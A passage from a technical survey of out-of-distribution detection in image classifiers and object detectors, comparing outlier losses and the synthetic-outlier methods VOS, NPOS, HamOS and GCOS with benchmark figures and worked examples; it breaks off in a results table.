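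Even a small mismatch between the training loss and the detection score can worsen detection. The uniform loss depends on all K probabilities, while maximum softmax probability depends only on the largest. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also used the same trained networks to score inputs by their cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. FPR95, again in its 2018 meaning, changed as follows.

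| Training data | Maximum softmax probability | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.50% | 9.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.50% | 33.31% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.99% | 7.45% |
| Places365 | 28.21% | 19.58% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each loss would teach an ideal network with unlimited data. Let q be the probability that an input comes from the ID data rather than from the training outliers, and c_k the probability of class k if it does. The ideal network then has these outputs:

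- with the uniform loss, p_k = q × c_k + (1 − q)/K
- with the hinge on energy, E = q × m_in + (1 − q) × m_out
- with an extra class, p_(K+1) = 1 − q

Energy and the extra class thus rank inputs by q alone, but maximum softmax probability after uniform training also depends on how clearly the input belongs to one class. For example, an ambiguous vehicle with q = 0.9 could equally be a car or a truck (c = 0.5 for each), while a suspicious object with q = 0.5 looks just like a car (c = 0.99). In a three-class network trained with the uniform loss, their largest softmax probabilities are 0.48 and 0.66. This score therefore ranks the ambiguous vehicle as more likely to be OOD, although its q is much higher.

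Ranking by q is optimal if the OOD inputs at test time come from the same distribution as the training outliers. They rarely do, and class information can then help. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an extra class and compared two scores, the probability of the extra class and the largest probability among the known classes. On CIFAR-100 images, FPR95 was 72.00% with the extra class and 55.16% with the known classes. On images of house numbers, the extra class did better, with 2.36% against 7.51%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the largest known-class probability as the safest choice when the test inputs are unknown.

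### Which loss works best

Du and colleagues compared several losses on VOS outliers, using MS-COCO images as the OOD test data. They measured accuracy on the known objects with mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds objects and labels them correctly.

| Loss | PASCAL VOC, FPR95 | PASCAL VOC, mAP | BDD-100k, FPR95 | BDD-100k, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, learned class weights | 47.53% | 48.9 | 44.27% | 31.3 |
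| Logistic, equal class weights | 51.59% | 48.9 | 49.25% | 30.9 |
| Squared hinge | 49.75% | 46.5 | 54.29% | 29.5 |
| Extra class | 65.25% | 47.0 | 52.98% | 30.1 |

The full logistic loss did best on both datasets and kept the highest accuracy on known objects. But its lead over the hinge on PASCAL VOC is only 2.2 points, less than its standard deviation of 2.9 over three runs. Its lead on BDD-100k is 10 points, well above the standard deviation of 2.0 there. The extra class did much worse than the hinge on PASCAL VOC but better on BDD-100k, so its very poor result on PASCAL VOC may not be typical. The comparison doesn't include the uniform loss.

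With collected outliers, the differences between losses mostly disappear. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on five combinations of ID data and outliers. Average FPR95 was 60.83% without outliers, 19.53% with the uniform loss, 19.29% with an extra class and 18.89% with a separate yes-or-no output. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found an extra class less competitive than the uniform loss, but these results show that it isn't inherently worse.

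Studies disagree on whether the energy loss works better than the uniform loss. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with both losses on 80 Million Tiny Images and reported a lower FPR95 with energy, at 3.32% against 8.53% on CIFAR-10 and 47.55% against 58.10% on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used OpenImages as outliers, found 18.59% for energy and 15.20% for the uniform loss on CIFAR-10, and almost no difference on CIFAR-100. The test sets also differ, since Bitterwolf and colleagues included the other CIFAR dataset, which is much harder to detect than textures or scenes. They also fine-tuned the energy network for only ten epochs, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

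There is therefore little reason to expect one loss to work best in every setting. The results in VOS are evidence that the logistic loss has an advantage in object detection with synthetic features, but VOS also introduced that loss and used only two training datasets.

### Weights, batches and timing

The weight λ on the outlier loss can only be interpreted together with the loss formula. Liu and colleagues used 0.1 for the squared hinge, compared with 0.5 for outlier exposure on images. An energy that misses its margin by 10 gives a loss of 100 before weighting, far more than a typical cross-entropy, so the smaller weight doesn't necessarily mean the outliers have less effect on training.

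Du and colleagues also chose a weight of 0.1. They call their logistic loss "hyperparameter-free" because it has no margins, but it still needs a weight, and a bad one can ruin the detector. To avoid tuning on the real test sets, they compared weights using PASCAL VOC images with added noise as the OOD data. FPR95 was 59.20% with a weight of 0.01 and 54.69% with 0.1. With the largest weight, it rose to 99.33%, and mAP on the known objects fell from 48.7 to 36.4.

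The number of outliers per batch is a separate choice. Liu and colleagues used 256 outliers for every 128 ID examples. They average the loss over each group separately, so doubling the outliers only makes their average less noisy and shows the network more variety, without doubling their influence. If all examples went into one average, as they might with an extra class, the ratio would act as a weight. Changing the ratio would shift q for every input but wouldn't change how an ideal network ranks inputs by q. It can change the ranking when the score also uses class probabilities.

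Training can include outliers from the start, or a trained network can be fine-tuned with them. Hendrycks and colleagues compared both approaches on CIFAR-10, using the 2018 definition of FPR95.

| Training | Classification error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 5.16% | 34.94% |
| Fine-tuning with outliers | 5.27% | 9.50% |
| Outliers from the start | 4.26% | 6.15% |

They still fine-tuned in most experiments, because training from scratch takes longer and sometimes needs more memory.

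Training on outliers can improve the features as well as the final layer. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a yes-or-no output and a CIFAR-10 classifier in one network, FPR95 for the classifier's own maximum softmax probability fell from 53.01% to 29.34%, even though no outlier loss acted on the classifier's logits. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 barely changed.

Synthetic feature vectors enter the network just before the classification layer. The loss on them can adjust that layer and any output built on it, but it can't directly train the earlier layers, which compute features from images. The ID half of an energy loss does train those layers. The uniform loss has no ID half, so with synthetic features it can affect the earlier layers only indirectly, by changing the classification layer.

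The loss on outlier feature vectors also shouldn't start too early, since a new network's features don't yet separate the classes. Du and colleagues trained their PASCAL VOC detector for 18,000 steps and varied the step at which the outlier loss began. Starting at step 2,000 gave an AUROC of 78.55% on the noisy images. Starting at step 12,000, two thirds of the way through, gave the best AUROC, 83.41%, and they used that step for their main results. FPR95 was lowest with a start at step 10,000, at 49.55% compared with 54.69% for step 12,000, so the best step is less certain than the benefit of waiting.

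## Sampling outliers from a Gaussian fitted to the features

Du and colleagues' virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, samples many vectors from it and keeps the least likely ones as outliers.

### Why features are easier to sample than pixels

Features are easier to sample than pixels mainly because there are fewer of them. In the object detectors that Du and colleagues trained, 1,024 numbers describe each object just before the classification layer. The GAN in their comparison produced colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers each. Fitting a Gaussian requires estimating a covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. This matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries for 1,024 features and about 450 million for 30,000 pixel values.

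Features also have a simpler distribution than pixels. Photographs of cars differ in colour, angle and background, so a random sample drawn around the average car photograph would look like a noisy blur. But a trained classifier maps most of those photographs to the same region of feature space, because its last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries. Du and colleagues add that image generators are hard to train. However, people can't tell by looking at a feature vector whether it resembles a real unknown object.

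### The algorithm

VOS assumes that the features of class k follow a Gaussian with its own mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The classes can therefore have different centres, but they all have the same shape and size. Each training step works as follows:

1. Add the features of the new training examples to a queue for their class, and drop the same number of old ones.
2. Average each queue to get μ_k. Subtract this mean from the features in the queue, pool the differences from all classes and compute Σ from them.
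3. For each class, draw 10,000 random vectors from the Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance Σ.
4. Compute the likelihood of each draw and keep the least likely one.
5. Pass the kept vectors through the last layer to get their logits, and compute their energies.
6. Add the weighted logistic energy loss to the ordinary training loss.

For the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, each step makes 200,000 draws and keeps 20 of them.

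Formally, an outlier is any draw with a likelihood below a small threshold ε. Likelihoods in 1,024 dimensions can be so tiny that a fixed threshold is impractical, so Du and colleagues rank the draws by likelihood instead. Within a class, a draw's likelihood depends only on its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, so the least likely draw is the one with the greatest distance.

The queues hold 1,000 features per class for PASCAL VOC and 300 for BDD-100k, where some classes have few objects. The classes almost have to share Σ, because 1,000 vectors from one class show no variation in some directions of a 1,024-dimensional space and so can't determine a full covariance matrix. Together, the 20 queues for PASCAL VOC hold 20,000 vectors, or about 20 per dimension. The ten queues for BDD-100k hold only 3,000, or about three per dimension, which makes the estimate much noisier.

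Longer queues generally improved detection. On the noisy PASCAL VOC images from the tuning experiments, AUROC was 77.04% with 50 features per class and 83.41% with 1,000. The improvement wasn't steady, since a queue of 400 gave only 77.68%.

*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, from the public library pytorch-ood, reuses parts of the original VOS code. It computes no outlier loss until every queue is full, so the loss cannot start before the rarest class has filled its queue. It also adds 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of Σ, so that every direction has some variance even if the stored features do not vary along it. The code keeps the draws with the lowest density, although the library's documentation describes them as those with the highest.

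### How far from the data the outliers lie

In hundreds of dimensions, the least likely draws from a Gaussian lie only slightly farther from the mean than the rest, whereas in two dimensions they lie far outside the class. The table gives distances calculated for a Gaussian with unit covariance, where every feature has a variance of 1 and no two features are correlated. The same numbers apply to any other Gaussian if distance means Mahalanobis distance. The third column gives the distance that, on average, one draw in 10,000 exceeds.

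| Dimensions | Average distance from the mean | Most extreme of 10,000 draws | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 4.3 | 242% |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 24% |
| 512 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 12% |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 8% |

In two dimensions, the share of draws farther than r from the mean is exp(−r²/2), which equals 1/10,000 at r = 4.3. With more dimensions, the squared distance is a sum of many independent squares, one per dimension, whose random variations largely cancel out. In 512 dimensions, the distance averages 22.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so nearly all draws lie in a thin shell around the mean. Drawing more samples hardly helps, because the most extreme of a million would be at about 26.1, or 15% farther than average.

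If the Gaussian fits, VOS outliers lie just outside the real data. Two ordinary draws in 512 dimensions are about 32 apart, because they deviate from the mean in nearly perpendicular directions. The selected outlier is about 34 from an ordinary draw, so it is only slightly farther from real examples than they are from one another.

Du and colleagues want the outliers to lie close to each class, since that should produce a compact boundary around it. But these outliers could be too close for the last layer to separate. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so it measures deviation from the class mean along a single direction. Along any such direction, the selected outliers typically deviate only 12% more than ordinary draws. If the logit for "car" has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 for real cars, it has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.12 for the outliers. The energies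 of real cars and outliers, computed from these logits, would overlap almost completely, whatever the weights of the last layer.

If real features followed the fitted Gaussian exactly, the network could learn very little from the outliers. The success of VOS suggests that its outliers differ from real features in other ways. They may differ in sign, because many networks apply a ReLU before the last layer, so their real features are never negative, while a Gaussian draw can be.

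The number of draws kept also seems to affect performance more than their distance from the mean can explain. When Du and colleagues kept ten draws per class instead of one, AUROC on the noisy images fell from 83.41% to 74.33%. In 1,024 dimensions, the tenth most extreme draw is only about 1% closer to the mean than the most extreme one. Keeping ten also means training on ten times as many outliers, which may itself have affected the result. FPR95 varied erratically with the number of draws. It was 57.57% with five and 60.12% with eight, but 74.03% with a number in between.

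### Detection results

In their main experiments, Du and colleagues compared VOS with the energy score applied to a detector they trained without outliers. They checked the OOD images by hand to make sure none contained a known class.

| Training data | OOD images | FPR95, energy | FPR95, VOS | AUROC, energy | AUROC, VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO | 56.89% | 47.53% | 83.69% | 88.70% |
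| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 58.69% | 51.33% | 82.98% | 85.23% |
| BDD-100k | MS-COCO | 60.06% | 44.27% | 77.48% | 86.87% |
| BDD-100k | OpenImages | 54.97% | 35.54% | 79.60% | 88.52% |

Adding VOS outliers to training hardly changed accuracy on the known objects. Mean average precision went from 48.7 to 48.9 on PASCAL VOC and from 31.2 to 31.3 on BDD-100k.

Energy was the best existing method for PASCAL VOC against MS-COCO, so the 9.4-point reduction there is a fair measure of progress. On BDD-100k, the strongest competitor was CSI, which trains with a contrastive loss and rotated images. Its FPR95 was 47.10% on MS-COCO and 37.06% on OpenImages. VOS was better by only 2.8 and 1.5 points, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.7 over three runs. With a RegNetX backbone, the FPR95 of VOS on BDD-100k against MS-COCO fell to 36.61%, but the competing methods all used the original backbone, so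 that result doesn't show a larger benefit from the outliers.

These measures cover only objects that the detector draws a box around, so an unknown object that it misses doesn't count as an error. On BDD-100k, the detector trained with VOS found 25% more OOD objects than the ordinary detector and rejected 63% more of them.

VOS also improved OOD detection in image classification. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell from 33.01% with the energy score to 24.87% for a WideResNet and from 27.44% to 22.47% for a DenseNet. The WideResNet's accuracy was 94.68%, compared with 94.84% without outliers. However, all six test sets were far-OOD, and later reruns on other datasets gave mixed results.

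Du and colleagues also tried fitting the Gaussian to features from one layer earlier. This raised FPR95 on MS-COCO images from 47.53% to 50.24% for models trained on PASCAL VOC and from 44.27% to 49.66% for those trained on BDD-100k. They argue that the final features work better because these separate the classes more clearly.

### Other sources of outliers

The comparison with the energy score doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers, because VOS also changes the loss and learns a weight for each class. A second experiment on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO varied the source of the outliers. The first row shows the energy score without outliers for reference.

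| Source of outliers | AUROC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69% | 48.7 |
| Images from a GAN | 83.67% | 48.5 |
| Mixup (blends of two known objects) | 61.23–63.99% | 44.3–46.9 |
| Real features with noise added | 66.67–68.02% | 48.6–48.7 |
| Background regions of the training images | 63.45–77.26% | 48.1–48.5 |
| Plain Gaussian noise as features | 85.98% | 48.5 |
| VOS | 88.70% | 48.9 |

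Plain noise, which ignores the class means and the covariance, raises AUROC by 2.3 points, almost half of the 5.0-point gain from VOS. Estimating the Gaussians and selecting unlikely draws adds the other 2.7 points, a little over twice VOS's standard deviation of 1.2. Some of the gain from noise may come from the loss itself, since it lowers the energy of real examples as well as raising that of outliers.

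Most of the other sources of outliers made detection much worse than training without outliers. Du and colleagues attribute the poor result for background regions to their similarity to the known objects. Blended objects and slightly noisy features could have the same problem. But closeness to real data can't alone explain the difference from VOS, because VOS outliers are also close to real data, as calculated above.

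The rows also differ in more than the source of the outliers. The paper says all variants use the same loss, but also that the classifier was trained to predict uniform class probabilities on the GAN and mixup images. The comparison between plain noise and VOS is cleaner because both use feature vectors and the same energy loss.

### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

*VOS* assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian, which *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* criticises as too restrictive. How well the assumption holds depends on the network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the same model, with class means and a shared covariance, on the features of ImageNet classifiers. If the model were correct, feature vectors from the same class would have similar lengths, for the same reason that Gaussian draws lie in a thin shell.

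In the SwinV2-B network, the lengths varied much more than that, both within and between classes. Deviations from the class means also had heavy tails, with extreme values more common than in a Gaussian. A DeiT3 network had the same problem. But the features of ViT-augreg, a similar network trained with carefully chosen augmentation and regularisation, behaved roughly as expected.

Müller and Hein also measured how much the variance of individual classes differs from the shared variance. The average squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for ViT-augreg. Taking square roots gives a typical difference of about 50% for the first two networks and 22% for the third.

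Differences of this size would matter for VOS because its outliers lie so close to the data. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, so the selected outlier would be only 8% farther from the mean than an ordinary draw. In a class with 17% more variance than the shared estimate, ordinary examples already lie at that distance, so VOS would treat vectors as outliers even though they are no farther out than real examples. In an unusually compact class, the outliers would lie farther out than intended. However, Müller and Hein did not test VOS, and training with it could change the features.

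A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have more Gaussian features. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, and ViT-augreg 84.5%. But when Müller and Hein used Mahalanobis distance to detect images from NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, FPR95 (lower is better) was 58.2% for SwinV2-B and 31.3% for ViT-augreg. Scaling each feature vector to length one reduced SwinV2-B's variance differences from 0.26 to 0.12 without retraining.

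However, VOS doesn't seem to need the Gaussian to fit the features well. Du and colleagues compared it with a detector that scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which relies on the same kind of Gaussian model. For PASCAL VOC against MS-COCO, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 59.25%, close to chance, while VOS reached 88.70%. On BDD-100k, the Mahalanobis detector did far better, at 84.92%.

### Samples that fall inside another class

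VOS computes the likelihood of each draw only for the class it came from. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* points out that a vector unlikely for one class may be likely for another. Training would then raise the energy of vectors that look like real members of the second class.

In two dimensions, an outlier sampled from one class can easily land among ordinary examples of another. Suppose that cars and trucks both have unit covariance and that their means are 6 apart. If the most extreme car draw is 4.3 from the car mean, directly towards the truck mean, it is only 1.7 from the truck mean.

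In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the line between the two means, so the car outlier would be about 26 from the truck mean, while an ordinary truck is 22.6 from it. Such collisions should therefore be rare if the classes share a covariance. They become likely if trucks have about a third more variance than the shared estimate, because ordinary trucks then also lie about 26 from their mean. The objection is strongest where the classes differ in spread, as they did in two of Müller and Hein's networks.

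The normalizing-flow work supports its objection with a plot of likelihoods for known objects, background regions and synthetic outliers. The Gaussians from VOS separate these groups much less clearly than the more flexible density model proposed in the normalizing-flow work. The plot is evidence that the Gaussians fit the features poorly, but it doesn't show how many outliers fall inside another class.

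Two-dimensional maps of the features give only a rough idea of how close the outliers are to real data, because they distort distances. In a map by Du and colleagues, the outliers for "person" lie near the edge of the cluster of real people. In a map by Karzanov and Detyniecki, VOS outliers lie all around the clusters, including in the gaps between classes. Some of the clusters in that second map are round and others elongated, which doesn't match the single shape that VOS assumes for all classes.

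### Features that change during training

VOS fits the Gaussians while the network is still training, so the queues always contain features from slightly older versions of the network. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a queue of 1,000 features covers about a fifth of an epoch. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, so the same queue covers two epochs.

Early in training, the features of a class can move a long way while they are being collected to fit the Gaussian. The covariance then counts this movement as variation within the class, which makes the fitted Gaussian too wide. The classes also still overlap, so an outlier sampled for one class is more likely to fall among the features of another.

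This helps explain why Du and colleagues got better results when they waited until step 12,000 of 18,000 to start training on the outliers. Starting even later didn't help. AUROC on the noisy images was 81.37% with a start at step 14,000, about two points lower than with a start at step 12,000, and 82.70% with a start at step 16,000. A later start gives the network more stable features but leaves fewer steps for learning from the outliers.

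## Sampling outlier features without the Gaussian assumption

VOS treats each class as an ellipsoid, so it can place outliers badly when the features of a class form a long or curved cluster. Three later methods do not draw outliers from a fitted Gaussian. NPOS adds noise to features at the edge of a class, HamOS generates outliers along a path through the space around two neighbouring classes, and GCOS places them away from a class average in directions where the data hardly vary. Each method still relies on an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs will fall.

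### NPOS: noise around the outermost features

Tao, Du and colleagues introduced NPOS in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*. The method estimates how crowded a region of feature space is from the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, so it does not need to fit a distribution to the features. Sun and colleagues use the same distance as an OOD score.

The idea comes from rejection sampling, which draws candidates from an easy distribution and discards the unsuitable ones. In the ideal version, one picks a random training example, adds Gaussian noise to its feature vector and keeps the result only if the estimated density there is below a threshold. But most training examples lie in crowded regions, so most candidates would go to waste. NPOS therefore starts from examples at the edge of each class. Each training step works as follows:

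1. Store the newest feature vectors of each class in a queue.
2. Scale the stored vectors to length one and compute each one's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
3. In each class, select the m vectors with the largest distances as boundary points.
4. Make several candidates around each boundary point by adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction.
5. Keep the candidate with the largest k-th neighbour distance.
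6. Train a small network φ to tell the kept outliers from real features, alongside the ordinary classification.

Here φ receives the whole feature vector, not only the energy as in VOS. The detector does not use φ at test time. It scores an input by the largest softmax probability, computed from the similarity between the input's features and each class's prototype. The outliers can therefore improve detection only indirectly, by changing how φ affects the network's training on real examples.

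For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the queue holds 600 vectors per class, and the 200 in the sparsest regions count as boundary points. The boundary therefore includes a third of each class's queued vectors rather than only a few extreme examples.

The method assumes that the k-th neighbour distance is a good guide to density. Its main weak point is step 5, which compares candidates only with one another. If all the candidates around a boundary point land among real features, NPOS still keeps one of them. *OVOR* (2024), which applies the method to networks that learn new classes in stages, confirms that NPOS can output points that lie among the training samples. The energies of these points are very far from the threshold for outliers, so with a loss that grows with the distance from the threshold, they would influence training more than correct outliers do.

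The noise variance σ² practically fixes how far each candidate moves, because nearly all the noise vectors have about the same length, as with the Gaussian draws in VOS. With σ² = 0.1 and 512 features, that length is about 7.2. Tao and colleagues tried values of σ² from 0.01 to 10 and found that moderate values made little difference, while very large ones worsened detection. They suggest that very large values make the outliers overlap with ID data. But in 512 dimensions a long random step rarely leads into another cluster, so the outliers may instead have been too far away for the network to learn anything from them.

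### How much of the gain comes from the NPOS sampler

NPOS includes a classification loss that pulls each feature vector towards the prototype of its class. To separate the effect of this loss from that of the sampler, Tao and colleagues also trained a model with the same loss but with outliers from VOS. They fine-tuned the image-text model CLIP on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and averaged FPR95 over photographs of plants, two sets of scenes and a set of textures.

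| Loss on the known classes | VOS outliers | NPOS outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 19.16% | 17.94% |
| Loss for compact classes | 15.08% | 5.76% |

With the compact loss, the NPOS sampler lowers FPR95 by 9.3 points. With cross-entropy, the reduction is only 1.2 points, and that comparison is confounded because the VOS model in it uses a different outlier loss and detection score. NPOS therefore seems to need compact classes. This makes sense because a large neighbour distance more clearly marks the edge of a class when the rest of the class is tightly packed.

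NPOS has a smaller advantage with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. FPR95 was 37.93% with NPOS and 41.32% with VOS outliers under the same loss, while AUROC was nearly equal (91.22% and 91.19%). NPOS did much better on plants and textures but about seven points worse on both scene datasets.

Tao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. Average FPR95 fell from 27.88% with the original VOS to 10.16% with NPOS on CIFAR-10, and from 68.18% to 40.77% on CIFAR-100. The two methods differed in classification loss as well as sampler. The CIFAR-100 result on Places365 scenes looks odd. NPOS had an FPR95 of 80.41% and VOS only 29.95%, but Karzanov and Detyniecki later measured 84.00% for VOS on the same pair of datasets with a different network.

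### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HamOS draws random points from a distribution using a Markov chain, which moves from point to point, with each move depending only on the current position. This general method can be used when P(z) gives the relative density at each point z but there is no simple formula for sampling from it.

The simplest such chain is a random walk, which proposes a random step and accepts it if P is higher at the new point. If P is lower, the chain accepts the step with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old one, and otherwise stays where it is. Over many steps, the fraction of time the chain spends in each region approaches that region's probability under P. But small steps explore slowly, and large ones usually land where the density is low, so the chain rejects most of them.

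Hamiltonian Monte Carlo replaces the blind step with a simulated roll. It treats the current point as a ball on a landscape whose height is U(z) = −log P(z), so likely places are valleys. This height is the ball's potential energy, which has nothing to do with the energy score of a classifier. Each round gives the ball a random momentum q and lets it roll without friction. The total

H = U(z) + |q|²/2

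then stays constant, because the ball gains speed as it loses height.

A computer can follow the roll only in small steps. The usual scheme, called leapfrog, updates the momentum for half a step, the position for a full step and the momentum for another half. As an example, take a one-dimensional Gaussian with U = z²/2, whose slope at z is z. The ball starts at z = 1 with momentum 0.5, and the step size is 0.1:

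- momentum: 0.5 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.45
- position: 1 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 1.045
- momentum: 0.45 − 0.05 × 1.045 = 0.398

The total H rises from 0.6250 to 0.6251, only because the step size is finite. The chain accepts the new point with probability exp(H_old − H_new), which is 99.99% here. Because H barely changes, the ball can roll a long way and the chain will still almost certainly accept its final position.

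### HamOS: chains that start between two classes

In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang add a second output to the classifier that maps each image to a vector of length one, so the vectors lie on the surface of a sphere (in 128 dimensions for CIFAR). A contrastive loss pulls vectors of the same class together, and their method, HamOS, samples outliers on the sphere.

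For a pair of classes u and v, let d_u(z) and d_v(z) be the distances from z to its k-th nearest neighbour in each class. The "OOD-ness" of z is their average:

P(z) = (d_u(z) + d_v(z)) / 2

This is the density that guides the chain. The sampler works as follows:

1. For each class, find the four nearest other classes.
2. For each of these pairs, average the two class prototypes and scale the result to length one. Start a chain at this midpoint.
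3. Draw a random momentum and remove the part that points off the sphere.
4. Take three leapfrog steps with the potential −log P(z), each following the curve of the sphere.
5. Accept or reject the new position.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for five rounds and use the position after each round as an outlier.

With ten classes, this gives 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 outliers per training step.

The acceptance step has two parts. The first compares H before and after the roll, as usual. The second is needed because P measures only the distance from two classes, so a chain between cars and trucks could enter the region of the buses. Li and Zhang estimate how strongly the new point resembles each known class by averaging smooth bump functions, one centred on each stored vector of that class. They reject the point if its highest class probability is more than e^0.1 times the midpoint's, or about 10.5% higher.

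### Why the chain need not converge

Li and Zhang object that earlier samplers draw only from small regions near the decision boundaries. They want outliers of varied difficulty because the network learns different things from outliers close to two classes than from those far away. The midpoint between two classes has low OOD-ness, so a chain that starts there can pass through hard outliers before it reaches easy ones.

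Most uses of Monte Carlo require the chain to converge, running until its positions no longer depend on the starting point. Convergence matters when P describes something real, such as the uncertainty in a measurement. Here, P only guides the chain away from the known classes and is not meant to describe how unfamiliar inputs are distributed.

Convergence could even be harmful. In 128 dimensions, almost all points on a sphere are nearly orthogonal to any given direction. The OOD-ness hardly varies among these points, so a converged chain would produce almost random directions, most of them easy outliers.

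However, the default settings may defeat the purpose of starting at the midpoint. A random momentum in 128 dimensions has a length of about 11.3, so with the step size of 0.1, each leapfrog step rotates the point by about 65 degrees, and three steps rotate it by about 194 degrees. The slope of the potential is too small to change these angles much. Unless the implementation scales the momentum down, the first round would move the point almost to the opposite side of the sphere, far from the gap between the two classes.

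Two of the printed formulas also look wrong. The slope of −log P should be proportional to 1/P, but the paper uses P instead. The direction is still right, so the acceptance test would correct for the error, though it would reject more proposals.

A more serious problem is that the outlier loss, as printed, is the uniform loss without its minus sign, so minimising it would make the network more confident on outliers. The error is probably only in the text, since the results are good.

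In Li and Zhang's own tests, HamOS had a lower average FPR95 than NPOS on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Other samplers that follow the gradient of the potential also worked better than a random walk. HamOS depends on the assumption that the space around pairs of neighbouring classes is a good place to look for unknowns. It also has many settings, including the step size, number of rounds and rejection margin.

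### GCOS: steps in directions of low variance

In geometrically constrained outlier synthesis (GCOS), Karzanov and Detyniecki create outliers by starting from the average feature vector of a class and moving in a direction in which its examples hardly differ. If all cars have nearly the same value along some direction, even a small change along it produces a feature vector unlike a car's.

Principal component analysis finds these directions. It describes the variation in a set of vectors with perpendicular directions, ordered from the most variance to the least. GCOS sets aside the leading directions that together account for 90% of the variance and uses the rest. The sampler has these steps:

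1. At the start of each epoch, run a held-out calibration set through the network and compute the Mahalanobis score of each example for its own class.
2. Record the 95th and 99th percentiles of these scores for each class.
3. During training, find the low-variance directions of each class from a queue of recent features.
4. Along such a direction v, find the two step lengths α at which the score of μ + αv reaches the two percentiles, where μ is the class average.
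5. Draw α at random between these two lengths, choose a random sign and use the resulting point as an outlier.

Karzanov and Detyniecki call the region between the two percentiles the conformal shell. For a step of length α along a single principal direction with variance s, the Mahalanobis score is α²/s. Suppose s is 0.01 and the scores at the two percentiles are 9 and 16. The score reaches 9 at α = 0.3, because 0.09/0.01 = 9, and 16 at α = 0.4. The outlier then lies between 0.3 and 0.4 from the average, or three to four standard deviations. In a direction with variance 1, the same thresholds would give steps between 3 and 4.

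This search works only if the score rises steadily along the direction. Mahalanobis distance does, but a classifier's energy can rise and fall, especially early in training. GCOS therefore uses Mahalanobis distance to place the outliers and uses energy in the margin loss and at test time.

In many dimensions, GCOS outliers differ greatly from VOS outliers. The network in the main experiments has 128 features. If these features were Gaussian, the two percentiles would be about 155 and 168. An ordinary example reaches such a score through small deviations in all 128 directions, but a GCOS outlier deviates in only one. It therefore lies 12 to 13 standard deviations from the average along that direction, while real examples typically lie about one standard deviation away. A linear classification layer could separate such a point easily, whereas a VOS outlier deviates only slightly more than real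 data in any single direction.

GCOS doesn't need Gaussian tails because it computes its percentiles from the data. But it still describes each class by a mean and a set of straight directions, which suits classes shaped like ellipsoids better than curved ones.

It also needs enough calibration data. The dog dataset in the experiments has only 1,394 training images in ten classes. If a tenth of them are used for calibration, as seems to be the case for the digit dataset, each class has about 14 calibration images. Fourteen points can vary in at most 13 of 128 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in all the others. A tiny constant in the formula, rather than the data, would then determine how far the outliers lie from the average. If the score uses all directions, as in the printed formula, the 14 examples would also have identical scores, so the shell would have no width.

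### Why the shell carries no guarantee

The percentiles come from conformal prediction, a method for turning scores into statements with a known error rate. It scores how unusual each calibration example is. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so it exceeds their 95th percentile about 5% of the time.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new example with a calibration example wouldn't change any probabilities. Training with GCOS breaks this condition because the calibration scores determine where the outliers go, the outliers change the network, and the network then computes new calibration scores. A calibration example that has influenced the network is no longer interchangeable with a new one. Karzanov and Detyniecki therefore claim no guarantee for training and describe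 the shell as a heuristic. Even with exchangeability, the guarantee would only limit false alarms on ID data, not how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

They restore exchangeability by scoring a second calibration set after training, and then use the ranks for detection. This worked well on coloured digits, with AUROC up to 98.93%, but two of the three versions scored exactly 50% on dogs. They attribute this to the small calibration sets. With 14 examples in a class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 6.7%, so a test at the 5% level cannot flag anything as OOD.

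The third version had an AUROC of 2.40% on dogs, which means that the score ranked almost all pairs the wrong way round. Coarse p-values can't explain this, because they would create ties and push AUROC towards 50%.

### Results on near-OOD data

Karzanov and Detyniecki focus on OOD images from the same domain as the training data. They use four datasets:

- Colored MNIST, in which each digit has a fixed colour during training and a different one in the OOD images
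- Stanford Dogs, with ten known breeds and five unknown ones
- MVTec, with intact factory parts as ID and defective ones as OOD
- Retinopathy, with retina images at five stages of diabetic eye disease as ID and other eye diseases as OOD

The table gives AUROC. NCIS is a competing method that generates outlier images with a diffusion model. The last column comes from a separate test with five random seeds.

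| Dataset | No outliers | VOS | NCIS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 85.60% | 94.71% | 96.72% | 99.50% | 92.90% |
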